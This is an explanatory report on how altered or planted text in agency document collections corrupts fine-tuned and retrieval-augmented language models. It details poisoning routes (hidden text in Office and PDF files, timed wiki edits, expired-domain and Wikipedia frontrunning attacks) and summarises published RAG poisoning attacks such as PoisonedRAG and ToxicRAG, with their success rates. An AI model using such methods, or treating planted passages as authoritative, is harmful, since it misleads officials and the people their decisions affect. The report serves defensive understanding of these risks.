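# Data integrity risks when government agencies fine-tune language models on their documents or let models retrieve from them

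## Background: agency documents, language models and data integrity

Government agencies keep large collections of manuals, memos, reports, case files and outside submissions. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and the text it learned from included few of these documents. Agencies can make a model draw on their documents in two ways. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches the documents for passages relevant to each question and gives them to the model with the question. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on chosen data, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Both methods make the output depend on the documents, so anyone who can alter the documents can alter the output. This is a data integrity problem, separate from the better-known concern that a model will leak secrets.

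### From a manual to an answer

Suppose caseworkers at a benefits office ask about eligibility rules all day. The office and its figures are invented, but Just Security's *The Law Already Supports AI in Government* uses a very similar case, in which a records officer at the Department of Veterans Affairs asks a RAG system about eligibility standards. The benefits office holds a policy manual, circulars that amend it, old decisions and letters from applicants. A caseworker types a question about how much a family of three may have in savings and still qualify. The limit in the manual is $6,000.

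The office has to prepare the collection before anyone can ask questions. Software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long, which the system stores and retrieves as units. Where the splits fall can matter a good deal, since the savings limit may land in one passage and the exception for disabled applicants in the next. A separate model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The system stores the passages and embeddings in a searchable index. The index holds copies of the passages, so if the policy unit corrects the manual on Monday and nobody updates the index until Friday, the model uses the old text until then. Someone with access to the index could also change a passage there without changing the manual.

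When the question arrives, the system embeds it in the same way and looks for the passages whose embeddings lie nearest. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding q and a passage with embedding p:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the query's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), that of a passage on savings limits is (0.8, 0.6), and that of a passage on office parking is (1, 0). All three have length 1, so cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers. The savings passage scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and ranks above the parking passage, which scores 0.6.

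That formula does not account for a document's date, author or truth. A withdrawn circular that gave the limit as $4,000 in nearly the same words would score about as high as the current rule, and so would a forgery. Designers can add filters for date or source, but these rely on labels that someone also has to write.

The system then takes the top few passages, say five, combines them with the question in one block of text, and passes it to the model, usually with an instruction to answer from the passages. The model answers that the limit is $6,000 and cites the manual. Its weights don't change. Just Security presents this as the great attraction of RAG for agencies, because the documents remain under the agency's control and a reader who sees the citations can check the source and trust the output. The agency does keep control of its documents, but a citation only establishes that a passage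 is in the collection. If someone has changed the figure in the manual, the citation leads the caseworker to the changed figure.

### From case files to weights

Now suppose the office wants a model that drafts decision letters the way its senior staff do. Retrieval helps less here, since no single passage contains the skill. The office instead picks some thousands of closed cases and turns each into a training example, with the facts of the case as the input x and the letter that went out as the desired output y. The training software computes what probability the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the real letter, and from these probabilities a loss:

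L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is high when the model gave the actual words a low probability. The software adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, moves on to the next batch of examples, and typically goes through the whole set a few times.

After that the office could lock the case files away and the model would still draft letters in the house style. It would also tend to reproduce the pattern of past decisions, including any pattern that nobody chose. The procedure lowers the loss on a doctored case exactly as it does on an honest one. And a supervisor who doubts a draft has no passage to look up, because no identifiable part of the weights corresponds to any one case. Just Security gives this as a reason to prefer RAG: once data has gone into the weights, an agency has trouble auditing it, deleting it or controlling it. (The legal side of that preference belongs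 with the official guidance.)

The two methods also differ in when bad data takes effect. A bad passage can affect output from the day the system indexes it until someone removes it. A bad training record has no effect until the next training run. After that, deleting the record doesn't change the model, so the agency has to retrain or repair it. An agency can also let a fine-tuned model retrieve documents, and then the same case file may influence the output through both training and retrieval.

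### What integrity covers

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance takes its definition of integrity from the US intelligence community's data management lexicon. Under that definition, integrity is how far people can trust data because of its origin, its history and its fit with the business rules that govern how it relates to other data. For data in movement, the lexicon adds a narrower test of whether the data "has verifiably not been changed unexpectedly" by a person or by a non-person entity, such as a program.

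This definition of data integrity does not require data to be true. The clause on business rules comes closest. If the manual and the payment system must carry the same savings limit, a mismatch will show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. Whether a text is unchanged, who wrote it and whether it is true are separate questions.

To learn whether a manual has changed, an office has to compare the current copy with an earlier one. To learn who wrote a paragraph, it needs provenance, a record of where the data came from, who changed it and how. Someone must have kept that record when the changes were made. To learn whether the paragraph is true, the office has to look outside the document, at the statute or the facts of the case.

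A text can have a known author and no unauthorised changes and still be false, as when a policy officer types $60,000 for $6,000 and publishes the page through the proper channel. An unsigned letter about an applicant's undeclared savings, on the other hand, may be accurate. A harder case is an insider who misuses valid access, or an attacker who has taken over an insider's account. If an insider edits the limit, the log shows a legitimate user making a permitted change. The joint guidance notes that content credentials, which are cryptographically secured metadata about a file's origin and edits, do not by themselves allow anyone to determine whether the content is true.

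Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering data so that a model or retrieval system misbehaves. The officer's typing error is therefore not poisoning, even though a model that retrieves the page will give the same wrong answer as if the error had been planted. A poisoner chooses which rule to target, how to word the false text and often when to insert it, whereas honest errors occur more or less at random.

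### Permission to write as partial control

According to the joint guidance, machine-learning models take their decision logic from data, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. This describes fine-tuning exactly. RAG doesn't change the learned logic, but the substance of the answer comes from the retrieved passages, so the caseworker can still get the wrong figure, "$60,000", even when the model's weights are intact.

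Anyone who can write to the collection has partial control over the model, though few offices would list everyone with this access as a system administrator. In the benefits office, they include the policy unit, the clerks who scan incoming letters, the caseworkers who add notes to files, and the contractor who runs the index. If the index covers the mail, applicants have a little control too.

Software teams have long restricted who can change program code. Typically, a colleague also reviews each change, automatic tests run, and a version history lets the team undo it. If the savings limit were in the code of an eligibility calculator, a change from 6,000 to 60,000 would be subject to all of these controls. The same change in a manual that a model retrieves from can have the same effect on the answer, but it may be subject to nothing stricter than ordinary editing. The comparison between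 documents and code holds to that extent, and it is a good reason to review who can edit which documents.

Documents have less control over a language model than code has over a computer. A computer executes a line of code every time the program reaches it, but a passage takes effect only if the search retrieves it and the model follows it over the other passages and what it learned in training. Because this doesn't always happen, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. Malicious code can also delete a database directly, whereas a passage can do only what the surrounding system lets the model do. If the model drafts and a person decides, the passage can cause harm only if that person accepts the faulty draft.

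Documents are harder to guard than code for other reasons too. A reviewer can, at least in principle, work out what a line of code will do by reading it, but nobody can tell from reading one closed case among thousands how it will change a model's weights. A software team can also refuse contributions from strangers, whereas a benefits office has to accept text from people it has no particular reason to trust, and much of that text is mistaken or self-serving in ordinary ways. Requiring two officials to approve every incoming document would bring the office to a halt.

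Falsified manuals misled caseworkers before language models existed, but a caseworker with the binder open can see the date on the page, the circular clipped in front of it and the odd typeface of an inserted sheet. A model's answer reads the same whatever it is based on, and one altered passage can reach every caseworker who asks. The value of human review then depends on how closely people read. Lauren Kahn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, argued that the Pentagon must train its users against automation bias, the tendency to delegate too much to machines.

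### Where agencies stand in 2026

The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, shows how fast the exposure has grown. The War Department, as the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of Defense, launched it in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for controlled unclassified information. According to the launch release, retrieval-augmented generation and grounding in Google Search are used to make the output reliable. They can do so only to the extent that the retrieved text is reliable, and with web search some of that text comes from pages no agency controls. Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that ChatGPT and Grok have since joined Gemini on the platform.

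DefenseScoop reported the Pentagon's May 2026 count of GenAI.mil users as over 1.3 million in five months. In July, Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported 1.7 million, citing the department's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. By late September, Graham (2026) reported an official's figure for a single week in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. These are the department's own numbers, and they don't show how many users work with models connected to internal documents. How extensively people use the platform seems to vary a lot. In its May release, the Pentagon also claimed hundreds of thousands of agents (models set up to carry out a task with some independence), but one official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil or use it inside an inbox.

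According to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), the Defense Department designed GenAI.mil to bring models to existing data, and its deputy chief digital and AI officer, Andrew Mapes, described an expectation "from the top" that staff will share and expose their data. His office's data programme spans 800 sources and about 3 million users. Sharing more data improves the models' answers, but it also means that an error or a planted sentence in one unit's files can surface in another unit's work, where nobody knows the file's history.

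The Army already runs a system similar to the one in the benefits office example. Its chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, helps recruiters work out which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it, using a curated knowledge base of approved processes and guidance (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). Curation protects the collection by limiting who can write to it, but it also concentrates control in the curators. Elsewhere in the Defense Department, a model's output may become a label on the records themselves. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a pilot that applies AI to the classification process.

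Public data on use outside the military is more limited. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports an estimate by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that around 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude. Nobody has independently verified the estimate, and it does not distinguish offices that connect Claude to their own records from those that use it to edit emails.

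In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported a Pentagon plan to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, citing that report, says that models such as Claude already answered questions in classified settings, but that learning from the data would be new. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, accredited data centres would bring a copy of a model together with the classified data, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would get access only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to begin with a test on unclassified material such as commercial satellite imagery.

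No news report appears to have confirmed that the planned training has begun, or that the Pentagon has dropped it. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their models on its classified networks, which need not involve training them. In September it told Vincent that about 90% of its classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other vendors'. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, and traces the tools now on classified networks to prototypes that the companies agreed to build in July 2025. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reports that OpenAI's amended agreement, also heavily redacted, mentions "mission-focused" models. Such a model could be trained on classified records, or it could be an ordinary model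 with different instructions.

When an agency replaces one vendor's model with another's, it leaves behind any problems in the old weights but keeps its documents, so the new model can still retrieve any passage planted in them. If the agency fine-tunes the new model on the same records as the old one, any poisoned records become part of the new model's training data too.

Public discussion of the classified plan has focused on secrecy. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* that a model shared across the department could reveal information to staff without the right clearance. Data integrity is a separate problem, because the records include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which can contain things an adversary wanted the collector to believe. Analysts handle this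 by attaching caveats about the source. A retrieval system can return the caveat with the passage, provided the two stayed together when the document was split. Training turns the report into a small shift in billions of weights, and it is much less certain that the caveat will still qualify the report's claims afterward.

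## How altered or planted text enters a document collection

An attacker who wants to change the benefits office model's answers to caseworkers must first get text into the document collection. Most ways of doing this use ordinary office routines, which also let in honest mistakes.

### Who can write to the collection

Applicants send letters, bidders send proposals, and members of the public comment on draft rules. If an agency indexes what arrives, every sender has added text to the collection. Bidders have the clearest motive to plant text, since a proposal that sways an evaluator's model might win a contract. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, points to a similar practice already happening in hiring, where applicants hide text in their résumés that only the AI screener reads.

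Contractors deliver manuals, datasets and training material, often with text from subcontractors the agency has never dealt with. The official who accepts a 400-page deliverable checks that it meets the contract and probably doesn't read every sentence. *DenialRAG* (2026), a paper on attacks that need only one planted document, lists third-party imports, enterprise wikis and shared documentation among the private entry points.

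More people than expected may be able to add text to wikis and shared drives. A program that indexes a shared drive every night picks up whatever is there, and the people who save files to the drive may not know about the indexing. Abandoned drafts, training exercises with invented figures and sarcastic memos all become passages that a model can retrieve.

Intelligence and diplomatic offices also collect foreign news, broadcasts and social media, and some of the people who write this material may know who is collecting it. An attacker can plant text on the open web without breaking into anything. The public examples in *DenialRAG* are editing Wikipedia, publishing web pages that a system indexes, and using search-engine optimisation to push chosen pages up the results.

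Drafts written by models are a newer way for altered text to enter a collection. Suppose an applicant writes that the $9,000 in her account belongs to her sister. A caseworker asks the model to summarise the file, and the summary repeats the claim without the words "the applicant says". The caseworker saves the summary as a file note, so the next search returns an office document that presents her claim as fact. The claim may well be true, but it is unverified and now has the standing of an official record. A filter that admits only the office's own documents will let it through.

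Insiders, such as a policy officer or the contractor who runs the index, need no tricks at all, and may change only one digit.

### Secrecy labels and integrity levels

Classification doesn't stop altered or planted text from entering by these routes, because a secrecy label governs who may read a document and doesn't show whether its contents are accurate. A Top Secret document may contain a false rumour from a single informant, while a statute is highly reliable even though it is public.

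In *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, a Federal News Network commentary, Ron Wilcom of Clarity Business Solutions recommends tagging every document and passage with its classification, caveats, compartments, source system and access list. Wilcom worries that a system will retrieve a document above an analyst's clearance and summarize it. Access tags can prevent that, but they don't stop the system from retrieving a planted passage that the analyst is authorized to read.

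In the 1970s Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, worked out rules for integrity that mirror the rules for secrecy. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, also at MITRE, had already formalised the secrecy rules. If c is the secrecy level of a subject s (a person or program) or an object o (such as a file), then:

s may read o only if c(s) ≥ c(o)
s may write to o only if c(s) ≤ c(o)

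A program running at Secret can therefore read public files but can't write to them, which stops it from leaking secrets. Biba gave subjects and objects an integrity level i as well, and turned both inequalities around:

s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o)
s may write to o only if i(s) ≥ i(o)

Under these rules a trusted program can't take in untrusted data, and an untrusted program can't alter trusted data.

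A retrieval system on a secret network might download public web reports every night and index them beside analysts' assessments. Secrecy rules allow a secret system to read public text, and nothing leaks because the index is also secret. Suppose, though, that the assessments have a higher integrity level than the web reports. Analysts copy the system's answers into their assessments, so the system has to run at the higher level, and Biba's read rule then forbids it to read the web reports. If the operators lowered the system to the reports' level, it could read them, but its answers could no longer go into an assessment.

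The NSA guidance advises that a model's output should generally have the same classification as its input. An answer that draws on a secret cable and an anonymous blog post would then be marked Secret, and a busy reader might mistake that label for a sign of quality.

Few agencies could work under Biba's strict rules. An intelligence service exists partly to read things it doesn't trust, and a benefits office that ignored applicants' letters would have little to decide. Biba also described a looser "low-water-mark" policy, under which a program may read anything but drops to the level of the least trusted thing it has read. For an answer that draws on passages p₁ to pₖ, this would give:

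i(answer) = min(i(p₁), …, i(pₖ))

Even a small share of untrusted passages can give many answers the low label. If a tenth of all passages were untrusted and the search picked five at random, about 41% of answers (1 − 0.9⁵) would draw on at least one untrusted passage and get the low label. Real searches aren't random, so the true share could be higher or lower, but staff who see a warning on two answers in five will probably stop noticing it. Agencies can still use two parts of the integrity model. They can attach an integrity label to each passage and require someone to check a text before raising its level. The caseworker who saved the language model's summary raised the level of the applicant's claim without this check.

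### From file to passage

Suppose a consultancy sends the benefits office a chapter on savings limits as a Word file. The page header reads "Draft, superseded by version 4", and a footnote contains the exception for disabled applicants. The annex is a scan of an old circular. The file also contains last year's table of limits, which the consultant marked as hidden instead of deleting. A policy officer reads the chapter in Word, sees nothing odd and saves it to the shared drive for reference.

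The model usually gets the output of an extractor, a program that pulls text out of the file's underlying code, rather than the page that the officer saw. Li examined ten widely used extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and found 19 kinds of location where at least one extractor read text that a person can't see, and 12 where at least one dropped text that a person can see. Word stores headers and footnotes in separate parts of the file. If the office's extractor skips those parts but reads hidden text, the index gains last year's limits and loses both the exception and the word "superseded", even though nobody has attacked the system.

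Numbers can change as well. Excel can display amounts in thousands, so a cell containing 1,000,000 appears as $1,000. Li found that widely used extractors return the stored number instead. If the column heading is "$ thousands", a person correctly reads $1 million, but the model may read $1 billion. An attacker can create this mismatch deliberately. In Li's tests, a number-format attack misled all four chat assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, and three of four coding agents, in at least nine of ten trials. The files contained no instructions to the model, so there was nothing for malicious-instruction detectors to flag.

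PDFs have a similar weakness. A PDF stores characters as codes. The font turns each code into a shape on the page, while separate data turns it into text for search and accessibility. The PDF standard doesn't require the two to agree. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) built test files for 25 gaps between the visible page and the extracted text, and tried them on seven commercial AI services. Each service was exposed to between 12 and 21 of the gaps. Some of the files used hidden text. Others changed only the order in which extractors read the columns, which in a benefits table could separate each household size from its savings limit. Exposure depended mainly on the software that converted the PDF, so an agency that replaces its model but keeps its converter will probably still be exposed.

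Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, tested data loaders, the components that bring files into retrieval systems. Their toolkit, PhantomText, applies 19 techniques to Word, HTML and PDF files, either to add text that a reader won't notice or to disguise the genuine text from the parser. Across 357 scenarios with five popular loaders, 74.4% of the attacks succeeded. The team also confirmed the threat on six complete systems, including NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants.

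The 74.4% is a share of the scenarios the team chose to test. It doesn't measure the chance that a tampered file in an agency's inbox will change an answer, because after the file is loaded, the search still has to retrieve the passage and the model still has to follow it. The products may also have changed since July 2025.

A scanned annex contains only a picture of its text, so optical character recognition (OCR) software has to identify the characters, and a smudge can turn $6,000 into $8,000. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for hidden instructions in PDFs, notes that layout, fonts, colour and resolution can also affect the text the model receives. The smudge doesn't appear in the extracted text, so a wrong figure in the index looks no different from a correct one.

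The software then splits the text into passages, which can separate a rule from its exception. According to *Confundo* (2026), splitting also hinders attackers, because planted text often breaks up at passage boundaries and is then harder to retrieve, particularly if the attacker doesn't know the passage length. But the paper aims to generate planted text that survives splitting, so an agency shouldn't rely on it as a defence.

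Dates and status marks are easily lost when documents enter a collection. A "superseded" stamp may be an image rather than text, the date may appear only in the file name, and a label on a document isn't attached to its individual passages unless the software copies it. The NSA guidance treats missing metadata (information about data, such as how and why someone collected it) as a security risk because people can't interpret the data properly without it. It adds that an attacker may modify the metadata.

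### Text that changes between review and indexing

An attacker can alter a page after someone reviews it but before the system copies it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduced two such attacks on large public datasets, and the NSA guidance describes both.

Split-view poisoning targets datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. A curator collects the pages and publishes the list, and users download the pages later. If a domain expires in between, anyone can buy it and put new content at the old address. (Liu and Ming's "split-view PDFs" are a different problem.) According to the NSA guidance, an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some.

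For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images. That is at least 40,000 images. When they put 1,000 poisoned images into their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it, the attack changed the model's classification of the targeted image 60% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had used the attack in practice and found none.

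Frontrunning poisoning relies on predicting when a page will be copied. Wikipedia publishes a full copy of itself twice a month, and the copying software goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before the software reaches it. Editors usually undo vandalism on the live site within minutes, but the false text will remain in the copy.

According to the NSA guidance, attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. Carlini and colleagues estimated this figure without making any edits. They predicted when the software would copy each article and combined those predictions with records of how long editors had taken to undo past changes. The predictions were mostly accurate to within about 30 minutes. They considered the calculation conservative, but expected limits on rapid editing and bans on the attacker's IP addresses to keep a real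 attack below 6.5%. Their estimates for Wikipedia in other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

An agency that indexes on a fixed schedule has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the benefits office indexes its wiki every Friday at 11 p.m. An employee changes the savings limit at 10:50 and changes it back at 11:20. The wiki is wrong for only half an hour, but the index keeps the wrong limit until the following Friday. A caseworker who follows the citation on Monday finds the correct figure, so the wrong answer looks like the model's mistake. An honest error that lasts two and a half hours has about a 1.5% chance of being indexed (2.5 hours out of 168), but someone who knows the schedule can time a change so that it is almost certain to be indexed.

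An agency faces the equivalent of split-view poisoning when its system keeps downloading pages from links that were approved earlier. Suppose an official checks a charity's guidance page in March and approves its address, and the system downloads the page again every month. By June the charity may have closed, and someone else may own its domain.

### Controls at entry

Research on this stage has concentrated on attacks. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 64 attack papers and 56 defence papers by the stage at which each mainly acts. They counted 42 attacks that plant content before retrieval, but only 4 defences that protect the collection itself. Agencies can still do a fair amount to protect their collections through ordinary records management.

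A sensible start is to list every person and automatic account that can write to an indexed folder, and to revoke access for those that don't need it. This can greatly reduce exposure through wikis and shared drives. It doesn't protect against a policy officer who needs the access, a thief with that officer's password, or planted text in letters from the public.

Agencies can also hold new and changed files in quarantine, a separate store that the model can't search. The NSA guidance recommends checking data for malicious or inaccurate material before ingestion, keeping suspicious data out of storage, and signing the dataset as it enters. The delay alone helps when a source has many readers. Carlini and colleagues estimated that holding Wikipedia edits for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors undo in time from 50% to 90%. An annex to a benefits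 manual has far fewer readers, so a wrong figure could easily remain after the delay. Quarantine also delays genuine corrections. Indexing pages in random order over a longer period makes it harder to time a malicious edit, but it won't stop a false edit that nobody notices.

For approved links, the office can store a hash of each page and reject any page whose hash has changed. This stops split-view poisoning, but it also rejects harmless changes. A page that displays the current date, for example, would fail the check every day. Carlini and colleagues rechecked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images and found 2.9 million still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes.

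To catch hidden text and altered readings, software can compare the parsed text with the page as a person would see it. One way is to turn each page into an image and run OCR on it, but OCR errors will cause false alarms. This also costs more than text extraction alone. Li estimates that rendering a document and having a model read the images costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting the text. An agency also can't assume that a product always works from the visible page. Liu and Ming found one web service that excluded hidden text when processing short PDFs but included it with longer ones, possibly because it had switched to text extraction.

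Li's defence, Prism, uses the file's code to work out what text Office would display, and passes only that text to the model. This takes about half a millisecond per document, though unclear cases still need rendering. None of these comparisons will catch a false statement in plain view, because the page and the extracted text agree.

Removing invisible characters takes less work but catches less. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026), which examines Office files, reports that stripping invisible text misses most of the mechanisms the paper covers, because most of them leave both the displayed value and the extracted value in the file. Software can flag the constructions that make this possible, but five of them, including hidden columns and image descriptions, appeared in 2.75% to 16.5% of files in samples of ordinary documents. At the top of that range, reviewers would have to check 165 of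 every 1,000 files. Stripping can also damage legitimate text, including foreign reporting that an office collects, because Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible characters to control how letters join.

An office can apply Biba's levels by labelling sources with tiers. The benefits office might assign tier 1 to statutes and the current manual, tier 2 to case notes and contractors' work, and tier 3 to letters and web pages, then label each passage with its document's tier. The search could then favour more trusted tiers, or the answer could show that a claim comes from an applicant's letter. Staff can't use the labels to detect a false figure in the manual or a mislabelled document. Model-written notes should take the tier of their least trusted source. Otherwise, the applicant's claim about her sister's money moves from tier 3 to tier 2 when a caseworker saves the model's summary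 as a case note.

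## How planted passages change an answer in retrieval-augmented generation

A planted passage changes an answer only if the search retrieves it and the model follows it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) formalized these two conditions and measured how often an attacker can meet both. They presented the final version at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They describe their attack as the first of its kind, and later papers still use it as a baseline.

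### The two conditions

Suppose an attacker wants the model to tell caseworkers that a family of three may have $60,000 in savings, when the real limit is $6,000. The formal statement needs these symbols:

- D = {T₁, …, T_d} is the genuine collection, which contains d passages.
- Γ is the set of planted passages, so D ∪ Γ is the collection that the system actually searches.
- Q is the target question (about the savings limit) and R is the target answer ("$60,000").
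- E(Q; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. In most of the experiments k is 5.
- LLM(Q, E(Q; D ∪ Γ)) is the answer that the model writes from the question and those k passages.

The attack succeeds if:

LLM(Q, E(Q; D ∪ Γ)) = R

For a planted passage p, the retrieval condition is:

p ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ)

The generation condition is:

LLM(Q, {p}) = R

The search has to return the planted passage p among its top k passages, and the model has to give the target answer when p is the only passage it receives. Each target question counts as one attempt in the attack success rate.

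Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary. The retrieval condition clearly is, because a model can't use a passage it never receives. The generation condition is more of a design rule, because it tests the planted passage alone, while a real system gives the model several passages at once. A passage that produces the attacker's answer alone may fail to do so beside four genuine ones, and several passages that are too weak individually may produce it together.

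An attacker needs text that the search will return and that will also steer the model to the target answer. Researchers showed this by testing simpler attacks. When they planted copies of the question itself, the search returned them every time, but the model gave the target answer to only 3% of the questions in one dataset, Natural Questions. When they planted text optimised to steer the model without regard to the search, the search never returned it, and the success rate was 2%.

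Plain false statements did much better, even though they were not written to influence the search. On Natural Questions, they made up about half of the retrieved passages and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, another dataset, they made up nearly all of the retrieved passages and succeeded every time. An attacker may therefore need no special technique to mislead a model on a narrow topic, and an official who writes a mistaken memo can meet both conditions by accident.

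### PoisonedRAG's results

The experiments used three public datasets. Natural Questions has 2,681,468 passages and HotpotQA has 5,233,329, both from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO has 8,841,823 from web pages. Zou and colleagues picked 100 questions with short factual answers from each dataset, used GPT-4 to invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five passages per question. In the main setting, the attacker couldn't read the collection, query the answering model or learn which search model the system used.

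With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Before the attack, it had answered 70% to 83% of them correctly. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and several small open models, the attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 99%.

Five planted passages make up about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions collection. The attack also succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages, so a large collection offers little protection by itself. The share of planted text among the five retrieved passages matters far more than the size of the collection. In the main experiments that share was 89% to 100%, so the model usually received almost no genuine text that could counter the false claim.

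To see what happens when genuine passages are present too, Zou and colleagues fixed the number of planted passages among the five:

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted passage still succeeded about half the time when it appeared alongside four genuine ones. Some of the genuine passages may not have contained the answer, though, so fewer than four may have contradicted the planted one.

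The scoring probably overstates the attack's success a little. It counted any answer that contained the target text, including one in which GPT-4 said that the wrong composer wrote a musical "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. When the researchers read the answers, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. Some attacks failed because the planted text also mentioned the correct answer, and the model chose it.

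Giving the attacker full knowledge of the search model made little difference, so an agency gains little by keeping its choice of search model secret. General testing is also unlikely to expose the attack. Planted passages appeared in the results for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker hadn't targeted, and they changed none of the answers. A benefits office could get good answers to hundreds of ordinary questions before launch and still have a false savings limit in its index.

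### Why the search returns planted passages

A handful of planted passages can outrank millions of others. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, examined this for medical questions. The study covered 225 combinations of three medical collections, three search models, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted information. The collections ranged from about 126,000 textbook passages to about 2 million research abstracts.

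The planted passage appeared among the top two results in 58% to 100% of attempts, depending on the combination. For legal questions, which are closer to the documents an agency holds, the range was 78% to 92%. The study measured only whether the passage was retrieved, not whether a model would have repeated the planted information.

Xian and colleagues explain the result by the geometry of embeddings. Let f(q) be the embedding of the question q, and let q ⊕ t be a passage that combines the question's content with some other text t. When q and t have nearly perpendicular embeddings, the researchers found that roughly:

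f(q ⊕ t) ≈ f(q) + v, where v · f(q) ≈ 0

The added text moves the embedding sideways, so it hardly reduces the dot product with the question:

f(q) · f(q ⊕ t) ≈ f(q) · f(q)

Cosine similarity falls because the combined embedding is longer, but it can remain high. If v is as long as f(q), the angle between the question and the planted passage is 45° and the cosine similarity is about 0.71. The genuine passages that the search model Contriever returned for the medical questions were about 70° from the question on average, a cosine similarity of about 0.34. An attacker can write a passage as a reply to one question, whereas textbook and manual writers don't write each paragraph that way.

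The attacker has to anticipate the question, but not its exact wording. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions, the planted passages still ranked in the top two search results about 80% of the time in most cases. In another test, GPT-4 wrote 100 questions that doctors might commonly ask, and the rate averaged about 92% for one search model and document collection. Xian and colleagues note that medical questions follow standard patterns. Questions to a benefits office are probably at least as predictable, since hundreds of caseworkers apply the same rules.

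### Attacks with a single passage

Planting five passages about one question takes more access than planting one, and gives reviewers more chances to notice something odd. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question. *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, describes AuthChain, which also uses a single document and is meant to mislead systems on more complicated questions as well.

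*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared these attacks with its own and with a version of PoisonedRAG limited to one passage. The tests used 100 questions from each of the three datasets and four small models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The ranges below cover the four models, and the CorruptRAG figures are for the stronger of its two versions.

| Attack, with one passage per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
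|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

PoisonedRAG's planted passage only states the wrong answer, so it competes with the genuine passages. The newer attacks give the model a reason to discount those passages. CorruptRAG presents the correct answer as out of date, AuthChain adds evidence and signs of authority, and ToxicRAG gives a false account of how the facts changed and who confirmed the change. If the model also receives the manual's $6,000 limit, that figure fits the false story because the planted passage describes it as the old limit.

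Agencies are especially exposed to planted passages that claim to replace an existing rule, because their real rules change through similar notices. A genuine circular names the old limit, gives the new one and cites the authority for the change. Neither a model nor a caseworker can tell a good forgery from a genuine circular by its form, and a system set to prioritise the newest guidance might favour the forgery.

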